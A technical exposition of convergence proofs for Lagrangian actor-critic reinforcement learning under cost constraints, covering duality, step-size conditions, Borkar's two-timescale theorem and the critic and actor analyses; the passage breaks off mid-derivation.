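# Two-timescale stochastic approximation for Lagrangian actor-critic methods

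## The constrained problem and the three quantities that are learned

Lagrangian actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms for tasks that have a limit as well as a goal. Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, the policy, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward often leaves something out, so a walking robot may wear out its motors, and an automated bidder for advertising slots may overspend its daily budget. A Lagrangian method multiplies the omitted quantity, such as motor wear or spending, by a weight and trains the policy on the reward minus the result. It raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit.

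Such a method learns three things at once: an estimate of how good each situation is (the critic), the policy itself (the actor) and the weight on the constraint (the Lagrange multiplier). The right value of each depends on the current values of the others, so it isn't obvious that the process converges. Convergence proofs usually rely on stochastic approximation, the theory of finding a zero of an unknown function by taking repeated small steps based on noisy measurements of it. In the two-timescale version, some step sizes shrink faster than others. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) gave the first analysis of this kind for constrained problems. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) later applied the scheme, under the name RCPO, to neural-network policies for simulated robots.

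### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions. At each step the system is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and θ stands for its parameters, for instance the weights of a neural network. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight, the expected return of the policy is

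J_R(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the expectation runs over starting states, the policy's random choices and the transitions.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, a cost c(s,a), and a limit α. Write J_C(θ) for the expected cost of the policy. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ α.

Tessler and colleagues allow J_C to be a discounted sum like the return, an average per step (such as the mean torque on a motor) or the probability of a failure. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) uses long-run averages and minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which changes some signs but not the structure.

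The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy with J_C exactly at α may well exceed α in half of its episodes. Such a limit is too weak where rare large losses matter. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) instead constrains the tail of the cost distribution, through the probability of passing a threshold or the average of the worst outcomes. The constraint also changes the form of the optimal policy. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action per state, but *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the optimal policy of a CMDP is in general random.

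### The multiplier as a price

One could subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and tune the multiple by hand. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, object that no straightforward relation connects the weight to the cost of the policy that comes out, so that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. The Lagrangian turns the weight into a variable:

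L(θ,λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − α), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ converts units of cost into units of reward. The Lagrangian L subtracts λ for each unit of cost over the limit and adds λ for each unit under it. For advertising budgets, *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) calls λ the shadow price of budget. If λ is fixed, the term λα does not depend on the policy. When J_C is a discounted sum, maximising L over θ is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can be used.

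It remains to find the right price. Take a fixed policy and ask how low L can go as λ varies. If the policy respects the limit, the lowest value is J_R, at λ = 0. If it breaks the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. Maximising this lowest value over policies is therefore the original constrained problem. Lagrangian methods exchange the order of the two operations and solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over θ of L(θ,λ).

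The inner maximum, d(λ) = max_θ L(θ,λ), is the dual function. Let P* be the best return of any policy within the limit. For such a policy and any λ ≥ 0, the term −λ(J_C − α) is never negative, so d(λ) ≥ P*. This inequality is called weak duality, and the min-max problem is to find the smallest of these upper bounds on P*. For each fixed θ, L is a straight line in λ, and a maximum of straight lines is convex, so minimizing d over λ is a convex problem however complicated the policies are.

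The tightest bound may still lie above P*, and the difference is the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over the set of all policies if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside the limit (Slater's condition). For a parametrised class such as neural networks, they bound the gap by a multiple of the approximation error.

With a zero gap, optimal θ* and λ* satisfy complementary slackness, a standard result in textbooks such as that of Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*:

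λ*(J_C(θ*) − α) = 0.

The Lagrangian L(θ*,λ*) equals P* + λ*(α − J_C(θ*)) and is at most d(λ*) = P*. The added term cannot be negative, so it must be zero, which means that either the policy meets the limit exactly or λ* is zero. By a similar argument, loosening the limit from α to α + u raises the bound d(λ*) by λ*u, so the best achievable return can rise by at most λ*u.

### A two-action example

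Consider a single decision between two actions. The risky action gives reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe action gives 0 and 0. Let p be the probability of the risky action and let the limit be 0.3. Then J_R and J_C both equal p, and the best policy within the limit is plainly p = 0.3. The Lagrangian is

L(p,λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ.

For λ below 1, the coefficient of p is positive, so p = 1 maximises L and d(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. For λ above 1, p = 0 maximises L and d(λ) = 0.3λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where d reaches its minimum of 0.3. This equals P*, so the duality gap is zero, and the solution is p = 0.3 with λ = 1. This value of λ is also the rate at which the optimal reward increases as the limit is loosened, so loosening the limit by 0.01 adds 0.01 of reward.

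At λ = 1 the coefficient of p is zero, so every p between 0 and 1 gives the same L. Knowing the correct λ is therefore not enough to choose the policy, and the constraint is also needed to get p = 0.3. The dual function has a kink at λ = 1. Lu and colleagues trace such kinks in CMDPs to non-unique maximisers and remove them by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward, which makes the maximiser unique at every λ.

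### The three updates

In a real task, nobody can write down J_R and J_C as functions of θ. The algorithm has only sampled transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward, a cost and a next state. It uses these samples to estimate update directions and takes small steps along them.

The critic is a function V̂(s;v) with parameters v. It estimates the expected discounted sum of r − λc from state s onwards under the current policy. The true value of a state equals the expected penalised reward of one step plus γ times the value of the next state. The temporal-difference error measures how far one transition departs from that equation:

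δ = r − λc + γV̂(s′;v) − V̂(s;v).

The critic's step reduces the discrepancy:

v ← v + η_v δ ∇_v V̂(s;v).

η_v is the step size. The multiplier λ appears in δ and the policy generates the transitions, so the correct v changes whenever λ or the policy changes.

The actor uses the same error in a policy-gradient step:

θ ← θ + η_θ δ ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s).

A positive δ means that the action was better than the critic's estimate for that state, and the step makes the action more probable. With an exact critic, these steps point on average along the gradient of L in θ, if states are weighted by their discounted visit frequency. The critic need not be exact, because the gradient depends on the action values only through their projection onto the span of the components of ∇_θ log π_θ, as Konda and Tsitsiklis observe in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*. A linear critic of action values with as many parameters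 as the actor can therefore represent everything the gradient requires, even if the number of states is enormous.

The multiplier follows the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − α)).

The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − α), so this update is a descent step on L, and the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the update is also a stochastic gradient step on the dual function, but only if the policy that produced the data maximises L for the current λ. A half-trained actor does not meet this condition. Since J_C is unknown, it has to be estimated. Tessler and colleagues use sampled values of the original constraint, while Panda and Bhatnagar keep a running average of the cost and update it with the critic's step size. Both algorithms also cap λ from above,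 a projection that keeps the iterates bounded.

### Step sizes

All three updates have the form x ← x + η_k(h(x) + noise), where k counts the steps and h is a function whose zero one wants. The classical requirements on η_k carry the names of Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who introduced stochastic approximation in 1951:

Σ η_k = ∞ and Σ η_k² < ∞.

The first condition lets the iterate travel any distance. If the step sizes had a finite sum, an iterate that started far enough from the zero would stall before reaching it. The second condition makes the effect of later noise shrink to zero. If the measurement errors are uncorrelated and have variance σ², the total error that enters after step n has variance σ² times the sum of η_k² from n onwards, which goes to zero as n grows. The choice η_k = 1/k meets both conditions, while 1/k² fails the first and 1/√k fails the second. A constant step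 size also fails the second, and the iterate then typically keeps fluctuating around the zero.

Estimating a mean is a familiar case. If the kth observation y moves the estimate x by (y − x)/k, the estimate after k observations is exactly their average. Konda and Tsitsiklis impose both conditions on the step sizes of the critic and actor, and Tessler and colleagues impose them on those of the actor and multiplier. The ratio of the step sizes in each pair must also satisfy a condition.

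### Why the three run together

Dual descent is a nested procedure for the min-max problem. It fixes λ, trains a policy to convergence on r − λc, measures the policy's cost, adjusts λ and repeats. Paternain and colleagues show that, for a single constraint, it needs at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε) multiplier steps, where λ₀ is the initial multiplier, η the step size and ε the tolerance. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 1, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 500 steps, each a complete reinforcement learning run. They call this potentially "computationally prohibitive". Much of the computation would also go into training precise policies for the wrong values of λ. In the two-action example, a full solve at λ = 0.5 returns p = 1, which is useful only as a sign that λ is too low.

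The alternative is to take one policy step, then one multiplier step, and repeat. Paternain and colleagues compared this with solving the inner problem exactly, on a grid where the short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished with the exact solution. It shrank more slowly with single policy-gradient steps, for which they prove only that the gap reaches a neighbourhood of zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge with both methods.

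Lu and colleagues prove a better bound for the method with an inner loop than for the merged loop. They bound the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed for the final policy to be within ε of optimal in both reward and constraint. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the bound is of order 1/ε² with an inner loop and 1/ε^3.5 with a single policy step per multiplier step, even after an accurate first solve (both up to logarithmic factors). These are upper bounds, so they do not establish which method is faster on a given task. The case for merging the loops is mostly practical, because it removes the need to choose how accurately to solve each inner problem.

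Merging makes the analysis harder, since each update now moves toward a target that the other two keep changing. Ordinary actor-critic methods already have this problem with two learners, and the standard remedy is to make the critic learn faster than the actor. Panda and Bhatnagar explain that a constraint adds a third rate, the slowest, for the multiplier. The basic theorem covers one fast and one slow variable, so one handles three rates by applying it twice, first with the critic as the fast variable and the other two together as the slow one, then with the actor as fast and the multiplier as slow. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) contains a layered proof of this kind, though its fast layer is the whole actor-critic pair and its middle layer is a learned stability function.

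As a result, the terminology is loose. Tessler and colleagues prove a two-timescale theorem for the actor and multiplier but call the version with a critic a three-timescale process. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes the same ordering as a "two/three-time-scale view". *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses "single time-scale" to mean that the policy and multiplier share one step size, regardless of the critic's.

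The basic theorem requires the timescales to be separated but does not fix their order, as Baelde stresses. Baelde also points out that Borkar noted that the actor and the multiplier could trade places. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) exchanges the roles of actor and critic. The constrained actor-critic proofs in Borkar's line nevertheless put the multiplier on the slowest timescale, because the actor and critic can then settle while the multiplier hardly changes.

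## How separated step sizes let coupled updates be analysed one at a time

The idea that the actor and critic can settle while the multiplier hardly changes rests on a general theorem about two coupled updates. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, proved it for a fast iterate x and a slow iterate y with the updates

x ← x + a_n(h(x, y) + M),

y ← y + b_n(g(x, y) + N).

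The values of x and y after n steps are x_n and y_n, the step sizes are a_n and b_n, and the measurement errors in the next update are M_{n+1} and N_{n+1}. The functions h and g are the drifts, or average directions of the updates. For the actor and multiplier, x is θ, y is λ, h is the gradient of L in θ, and g is J_C − α. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes x as the inner loop of a nested program and y as the outer loop, with both running at once.

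### The theorem and its assumptions

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the theorem with these assumptions:

- The drifts h and g are Lipschitz: for some constant L, moving the point (x, y) by a distance d changes neither function by more than Ld.
- The errors are martingale differences. Given everything that happened up to step n, M_{n+1} and N_{n+1} have mean zero, and their expected squared size is at most a constant times 1 + |x_n|² + |y_n|².
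- Both sequences of step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.
- The ratio b_n/a_n tends to zero.
- With probability one, x_n and y_n stay bounded.
- For every fixed y, the differential equation dx/dt = h(x, y) has a unique globally asymptotically stable equilibrium x*(y). This means that solutions from every starting point converge to x*(y), and solutions that start close to it stay close. The map x*(y) is itself Lipschitz in y.
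- The equation dy/dt = g(x*(y), y) has a unique globally asymptotically stable equilibrium y*.

Then, with probability one, y_n converges to y* and x_n converges to x*(y*). For the actor and multiplier, x*(y) is the best response, meaning the policy parameters the actor converges to when the multiplier is fixed at y.

A linear example shows that the separation can determine whether the updates converge. Let h = 3y − x and g = 2y − x. With y fixed, x converges to x*(y) = 3y. Substituting 3y for x in g gives dy/dt = −y, so y converges to 0 and x follows it. If x and y move at the same speed, however, the pair spirals outward. Slowing y by a factor ε gives dy/dt = ε(2y − x). The matrix of the system then has determinant ε and trace 2ε − 1, so the system is stable only for ε below 1/2. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) gives actor-critic methods as a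 practical case in which the joint equation is unstable at equal speeds and stable once one variable is slow enough.

The Lipschitz condition on x*(y) is more restrictive than it looks. In the two-action example, the best response jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 at λ = 1, so the theorem does not apply. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, it becomes the smooth curve

p*(λ) = 1/(1 + e^{(λ−1)/τ}),

which is nowhere steeper than 1/(4τ). The slow equation dλ/dt = p*(λ) − 0.3 then comes to rest at λ = 1 + 0.85τ, where p* is exactly 0.3. A small τ hardly changes the problem, but it makes the curve very steep near λ = 1. Borkar's 2024 paper also treats fast equations without a single equilibrium, where the slow drift becomes a set of possible directions.

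### The proof, one clock at a time

The proof uses the ODE method, which compares the iterates with solutions of ordinary differential equations. *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb and Bhatnagar, 2021) gives the proof for any number of timescales. With two timescales, it goes as follows.

If each update lasts as long as its fast step size, x_n falls at time a_0 + … + a_{n−1}. On this timescale, and without noise, the update of x is Euler's method for dx/dt = h(x, y), which solves the differential equation numerically by taking short straight steps. The a_n have an infinite sum, so time increases without bound. They also tend to zero, so later windows of fixed length T contain more and more steps.

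On the same clock, the slow update is

y_{n+1} = y_n + a_n[(b_n/a_n) g(x_n, y_n) + (b_n/a_n) N_{n+1}].

The iterates are bounded and g is Lipschitz, so g(x_n, y_n) is bounded. The first term in the brackets therefore goes to zero by the ratio condition. Over a window of length T, the drift can move y by at most T times the largest |g| times the largest ratio in the window.

The accumulated noise a_0M_1 + … + a_{n−1}M_n is a martingale, a running total whose next change always has mean zero. The bound on the error variance, the boundedness of the iterates and the finite sum of the a_n² keep the sum of its conditional variances finite. The total therefore converges by the martingale convergence theorem, so the total error added after step n shrinks to zero as n grows. The same argument applies to the slow errors b_nN_{n+1}.

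On the fast timescale, the limiting equations are dx/dt = h(x, y) and dy/dt = 0. With y fixed, the assumption about the fast equilibrium ensures that x gets close to x*(y) within a fixed time from any starting point in the bounded region. The actual y changes during that time, but the change tends to zero, and because x* is Lipschitz, so does the change in x*(y). Hence |x_n − x*(y_n)| tends to zero, whether or not y_n converges. In the linear example, x_n − 3y_n tends to zero for any bounded sequence y_n.

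On the slow clock, each update has duration b_n instead. The b_n also have an infinite sum, so time on this clock goes to infinity too. To show that y follows dy/dt = g(x*(y), y), Deb and Bhatnagar split the deviation from that equation into three errors. The error from taking finite steps is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the remaining b_n². Because g is Lipschitz, the error from replacing x_n with x*(y_n) is at most a constant multiple of the largest remaining |x_n − x*(y_n)|, which vanishes by the argument on the fast clock. The third error, from noise, vanishes as before.

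Small errors could still grow. Gronwall's inequality limits this growth. If a quantity starts at C and increases at a rate of at most L times itself, it is at most Ce^{LT} after time T. Applying the inequality requires g(x*(y), y) to be Lipschitz as a function of y alone, which again uses the Lipschitz condition on x*. For a fixed T, the factor e^{LT} is constant, and the deviation over a window of length T tends to zero.

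The factor grows quickly with T, so we can't compare y_n with a single solution indefinitely. Instead, we use the stability of y* to connect successive windows. We choose T long enough that solutions starting anywhere in the bounded region get close to y* within one window. Then y_n is near y* at the end of every late window, and solutions that start near y* stay near it, so y_n converges to y*. Since x_n stays close to x*(y_n), it converges to x*(y*).

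### Three rates

For the critic, actor and multiplier, Deb and Bhatnagar's conditions require η_θ/η_v and η_λ/η_θ to tend to zero. The ratio η_λ/η_v is the product of these two, so it needs no condition of its own. The equilibrium assumptions become nested:

- With θ and λ fixed, the critic's equation has a unique stable equilibrium v*(θ,λ).
- With λ fixed and v*(θ,λ) in place of the critic, the actor's equation has a unique stable equilibrium θ*(λ).
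- With both equilibria substituted, the multiplier's equation has a unique stable equilibrium λ*.

Both v* and θ* must be Lipschitz. The fast-timescale argument shows first that the critic gets close to v*(θ,λ), and then that the actor gets close to θ*(λ). The multiplier, which has the slowest timescale, is analysed last. It converges to λ*, the actor to θ*(λ*) and the critic to v*(θ*(λ*),λ*). Deb and Bhatnagar also show that an additional error in each update leaves these limits unchanged if the error tends to zero, so the theorem allows biased estimates if their bias tends to zero.

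The nesting increases the Lipschitz constants. If every function involved has Lipschitz constant L, the multiplier's drift after both substitutions can have a constant as large as L(1 + L)². For L = 10 this is 1,210, and it enters the exponent in Gronwall's inequality. This does not affect the limit, but it is hard to tell from the proof how long the iterates take to behave like the differential equations.

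The conditions also restrict the step sizes to a narrow range of decay rates. If each step size has the form n^{−p}, its sum diverges only if p ≤ 1, and its sum of squares is finite only if p > 0.5. All three exponents must therefore lie in (0.5, 1], with the critic's the smallest and the multiplier's the largest. For two adjacent step sizes, the ratio of the smaller to the larger is n^{−g}, where g is the gap between their exponents. The two gaps add up to less than 0.5, so at least one is below 0.25.

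Exponents of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are a natural choice. The last column of the table sums the first million step sizes, which gives the elapsed time on each timescale.

| Update | Step size | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | n^{−0.6} | 0.00025 | 626 |
| Actor | n^{−0.8} | 0.000016 | 75 |
| Multiplier | n^{−1} | 0.000001 | 14 |

Each adjacent ratio is n^{−0.2}, which is about 1/4 after a thousand steps, about 1/16 after a million, and 1/100 only after ten billion. Even the widest equal gaps between exponents, just under 0.25, would give a ratio of about 1/32 after a million steps. By then, the multiplier's elapsed time, measured by the sum of its step sizes, is only about 14 units, and one more unit takes another 1.7 million steps.

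Constant factors in front of the powers do not affect any of the conditions. A small ratio early in training therefore has to come from the constants, whose size the theorem does not specify. In the linear example, which needs a ratio below 1/2, gaps of 0.2 and 0.05 between the exponents both satisfy the theorem. With a gap of 0.2, the ratio falls below 1/2 after 32 steps. With a gap of 0.05, it stays above 1/2 for the first 2^20 steps, about a million, and the drift is unstable throughout that period.

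### Keeping the iterates bounded

Borkar's theorem assumes that the iterates stay bounded, which one usually has to establish separately, according to the 2024 paper. This assumption is substantial because the arguments about noise and the vanishing slow drift both depend on it. Instead of assuming boundedness, one can prove it from properties of the drifts or enforce it by projection.

Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, gave a criterion for iterates on a single timescale to stay bounded. It uses the behaviour of the drift h far from the origin, given by the limit of h_c(x) = h(cx)/c as c goes to infinity. Constants and bounded terms disappear in this limit, so h(x) = 5 + sin x − 2x becomes −2x. If the origin is asymptotically stable under the limiting drift, the iterates stay bounded because the drift pulls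 large ones back.

*A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes* (Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar, 2017) extended the stability criterion to two timescales. Deb and Bhatnagar extended it to any number of timescales, with one limiting equation for each. Deb and Bhatnagar show that if the fastest iterate is much larger than the slower ones, it shrinks by at least a quarter over the next window. It therefore ends up no larger than a fixed multiple of the slower iterates, and the same argument applies to the next timescale.

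This criterion does not hold for the multiplier of a CMDP with bounded costs. The drift J_C − α stays bounded however large λ becomes, so dividing it by c gives zero in the limit, and a zero drift cannot bring λ back from large values. Vidyasagar notes more generally that the criterion can never hold for a drift that grows more slowly than linearly.

Projection keeps the iterates bounded for any drift, since it moves an iterate that leaves a chosen bounded set back to the nearest point of the set. But it also changes the differential equation at the boundary, where an iterate can come to rest with nonzero drift if the drift points straight out of the set. The simplest case is a cap on the multiplier that is too low. The two-action example with an entropy bonus of weight τ = 0.1 has its equilibrium at λ = 1.085. If λ is capped at 1, it rises to the cap and stays there, with p* = 0.5 and a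 cost of 0.5, above the limit of 0.3.

False limits can also appear when the set contains the true limit. In the linear example, suppose x and y are both restricted to values between −1 and 1, with the true limit (0, 0) in the centre. For y above 1/3, x would converge to 3y, but the bound stops it at 1. The slow drift is then 2y − 1, which is positive for y above 1/2. There y climbs to 1, and the pair stays at (1, 1), where both drifts point outward. By symmetry, there is another false limit at (−1, −1). Both disappear if x may range from −3 to 3, since x can then reach 3y for every permitted y. A safe range for the fast iterate therefore includes x*(y) for every value that the slow iterate may take, not only the final solution. For an actor, the range has to include the best response to every multiplier up to the cap, which is hard to check for a neural network.

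### Samples from a Markov chain

Borkar's original theorem also assumes that each error has mean zero given the past. This holds if every update uses an independent sample, but a reinforcement learning agent usually learns from consecutive steps of one trajectory. If a walking robot is on rough ground now, its next few cost measurements are likely to be high. The expected measurement given the past then differs from the long-run average that the drift is supposed to represent.

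Borkar (2024) models this by letting h and g depend on the state Z_n of a Markov chain. The transition probabilities of the chain may vary with x and y, as they do when one of the iterates is the policy. If the chain has finitely many states and can get from any state to any other, it has a single stationary distribution π_{x,y}, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The differential equations then use the averaged drift

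h̄(x, y) = Σ_z h(x, y, z) π_{x,y}(z),

and the corresponding average of g. Averaging is legitimate because the chain acts as a further timescale, faster than all the others. It makes one transition per update, while the updates become smaller and smaller. With critic steps of n^{−0.6}, one unit of time on the critic's clock takes about 4,000 transitions after the first million. A chain that forgets its starting point within a hundred transitions has plenty of time to average out.

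Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise*, analysed two-timescale updates in which controlled Markov chains drive both iterates. They allow a chain to have several stationary distributions. The averaged drift is then a set, which gives a differential inclusion, where a solution's derivative need only belong to that set at each moment. They still assume bounded iterates, a compact state space, and a single fast equilibrium that is Lipschitz in the slow iterate y. They call this last assumption their most important because it links the two iterates.

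A variant of the theorem allows the fast equilibrium to be only locally stable, which would be more realistic for a neural-network policy. It applies only to runs that eventually remain in a compact subset of the region from which x converges to that equilibrium. The usual single-timescale result requires only that the run return to such a subset infinitely often.

Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove both boundedness and convergence with Markov noise. They use no projection, and the states need not lie in a compact set. Their main new step is a bound on the fast iterate,

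|x_n| ≤ K(1 + max_{i≤n} |y_i|),

where the constant K may differ from run to run. Earlier proofs compared x_n with the current y_n, and that comparison is not available in their setting. The largest slow iterate so far turns out to be enough.

The proof of boundedness divides the iterates by the largest norm reached so far at the start of any window. If this norm grew without limit, the rescaled iterates would follow a limiting equation like Borkar and Meyn's, in which x moves toward an equilibrium that depends on y. The overall norm therefore could not increase over the next window whenever x was too large relative to y. On the slow timescale, the rescaled y would follow a limiting equation that leads to zero. This contradicts unlimited growth, so the iterates are bounded, and convergence follows by the two-timescale argument.

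Mahadevan and colleagues also show that iterates with a bounded mean square can be unbounded. Chandak, Haque and Bambos (2025) claim almost sure convergence for the same kind of scheme by arguing that such iterates are bounded with probability one. In the counterexample from Mahadevan and colleagues, x_n equals √n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently for each n. The mean square is always 1, but the probabilities 1/n have an infinite sum, so with probability one x_n equals √n for infinitely many n and the sequence is unbounded.

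Mahadevan and colleagues prove convergence with linear function approximation for a method that estimates the value of one policy from data generated by another. They describe the result as the first of its kind. The method uses eligibility traces, which are decaying sums of past state features that assign part of each new error to earlier states. The traces include products of probability ratios between the two policies. These products can become arbitrarily large, so a theorem that requires a compact state space cannot cover them.

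Their theorem does not cover actor-critic methods, which they leave as possible future work. It assumes a chain with one fixed stationary distribution, but an actor's updates change which states the agent visits. The original and rescaled equations must also have unique, globally stable equilibria. The condition on the rescaled slow equation again excludes a multiplier with a bounded drift, so a constrained actor-critic would need projection or a different argument even if the chain were fixed.

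The theorem also does not widen the range of exponents. It replaces the requirement that the squared step sizes have a finite sum with the requirement that the step size times the chain's accumulated deviation from its average tend to zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this deviation can be of order √(n log log n) after n steps. With a step size of n^{−p}, the product therefore tends to zero only if p is above 0.5, the same lower limit as before.

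### A proof without differential-equation tracking

Vidyasagar's proof does not compare the iterates with solutions over windows of time. It follows a single number,

V_n = (1 − d)V_S(y_n) + dV_F(x_n, y_n), with d between 0 and 1.

V_S is comparable to the squared distance of y from its limit, and V_F to the squared distance of x from x*(y). Each is a Lyapunov function because it decreases along solutions of its own equation. With noise, V_n can increase from one step to the next, so the proof uses a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund. The theorem applies when the expected value of V_{n+1} given the past is at most (1 + f_n)V_n + g_n − r_n, where all terms are non-negative and the sums of f_n and g_n are finite. Under these conditions, V_n converges and the sum of r_n is finite.

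Here f_n and g_n contain the noise terms, which are of the order of the squared step sizes, and r_n is the decrease caused by the drifts. Since V_n converges, the iterates are bounded, so boundedness does not have to be assumed. The sum of b_n|y_n|² is also finite, where |y_n| is the distance to y*. Since the sum of the b_n is infinite, |y_n| cannot stay bounded away from zero.

Vidyasagar also remarks that boundedness requires only the finite sums of squares, not the ratio condition. The linear example contradicts this. It satisfies the assumptions on the drifts, with V_S = y² and V_F = (x − 3y)², but its iterates spiral outward without limit when the step sizes are equal and there is no noise. The ratio condition, which the theorem already needs for convergence, rules out this counterexample.

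The martingale proof gives a rate of convergence and allows for worse measurement errors than the ODE proofs. The errors may be biased, provided that the products of step size and bias have a finite sum. Their standard deviation may also grow, like n^ν for any ν below 0.5 when the steps are close to 1/n. Bias and growing variance both occur when one estimates a gradient from differences between noisy function values, since moving the two evaluation points closer together reduces the bias but magnifies the noise.

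In exchange, both equations must converge exponentially fast from every starting point, and Vidyasagar acknowledges that the martingale approach does not work well with several solutions. The training objective of a neural-network policy typically has many stationary points. The conditions on V_S also imply that the slow drift grows at least in proportion to the distance from y*, so a multiplier's bounded drift fails these conditions too.

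The theorem also does not cover the Markov noise in samples from a single trajectory. Given the current state, the next measurement has a bias that depends on that state and does not shrink during training. The theorem allows biased errors only if the sum of the step sizes times the bias is finite, and for this bias the sum is infinite.

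## Critic, actor and multiplier: the convergence proof from the fastest update to the slowest

To apply the two-timescale theorem to a constrained actor-critic, we find the differential equation behind each update and show that it converges when the slower variables are fixed. Borkar (2005) did this with multiscale stochastic approximation and the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. Later proofs follow the same plan but change the critic, the actor or the constraint. The critic's equation is linear and causes few difficulties. The actor's equation is gradient ascent on a function that may have many local maxima, which is the source of most of the weakness in the final guarantee.

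### The critic solves a linear system

Fix θ and λ, and let the critic be linear, V̂(s;v) = f(s)ᵀv, where f(s) is a list of features of the state, such as a robot's speed and joint angles. TD(0), the one-step temporal-difference method, changes v by η_v δ f(s). Since δ is linear in v, so is the average change, and the critic follows

dv/dt = Av + b, where A = E[f(s)(γf(s′) − f(s))ᵀ] and b = E[(r − λc)f(s)].

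The averages weight each state by the long-run share of time the fixed policy spends there. The critic can rest only at a solution v* of Av* + b = 0.

If A is negative definite, meaning that xᵀAx < 0 for every nonzero x, there is exactly one solution. The squared distance from it changes at the rate

d|v − v*|²/dt = 2(v − v*)ᵀA(v − v*) ≤ −2κ|v − v*|²

for some κ > 0, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^{−κt} from any starting point. This is the global stability that the theorem requires.

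To see why A is negative definite, let g(s) = f(s)ᵀx be the value function with weights x. Then xᵀAx = γE[g(s)g(s′)] − E[g(s)²]. In the long run s and s′ have the same distribution, so E[g(s)g(s′)] ≤ E[g(s)²] by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore xᵀAx ≤ −(1 − γ)E[g(s)²]. This bound is negative for every nonzero x if the features are linearly independent and the policy keeps visiting every state.

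With long-run averages there is no discount factor, and xᵀAx becomes −½E[(g(s′) − g(s))²], which is zero when g is constant. Panda and Bhatnagar (2024), in *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*, therefore refer to the requirements that the features be linearly independent and that no combination of them be constant. They also assume that the largest eigenvalue of A stays below the same negative number for every θ. Otherwise, the critic could become arbitrarily slow as the policy changes, and no fixed time window would be long enough for it to settle.

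The argument fails if the data come from a different policy, because s and s′ may then have different distributions. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 in one state and 2 in another, and the critic learns only from transitions from the first state to the second. Then A = 2γ − 1, so when γ is above 1/2, A is positive and v moves away from the solution.

The multiplier enters only through b, which is linear in λ, so the solution has the form v*(θ,λ) = v_r(θ) − λv_c(θ), where v_r and v_c are the weights that TD(0) would learn from the reward alone and from the cost alone. A change of Δ in λ moves the critic's target by Δ|v_c|, so the Lipschitz condition in λ holds whenever v_c is bounded. The dependence on θ is more complicated because a new policy changes the visit frequencies, which changes both A and b. To handle this dependence, the proofs assume that the policy is smooth in θ and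 that the chain approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate that is the same for every θ.

Linear features usually cannot represent the true value function exactly, and the TD(0) solution need not be the closest function they can represent. A standard bound limits its root-mean-square error to 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error achievable with any v, a factor of about 7 for γ = 0.99. More training doesn't remove this error, and it affects the actor's updates.

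Algorithms for long-run averages also have to estimate those averages. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) keep running averages of the constraint cost and the penalised cost, both updated with the critic's step size. Their method therefore updates five running estimates at three rates. By the time the multiplier has moved noticeably, the average of the constraint cost has settled at the value for the current policy.

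### The actor climbs a biased gradient

On the actor's clock the critic sits at v*(θ,λ) and λ stands still. The actor follows

dθ/dt = ∇_θL(θ,λ) + e(θ,λ),

where e is the bias caused by the critic's approximation error. The critic's estimate appears twice in δ, once for s and once for s′. An error at s does no harm on average, because ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) averages to zero over the actions in any state. What remains is

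e = γE[(V̂(s′) − V(s′)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)],

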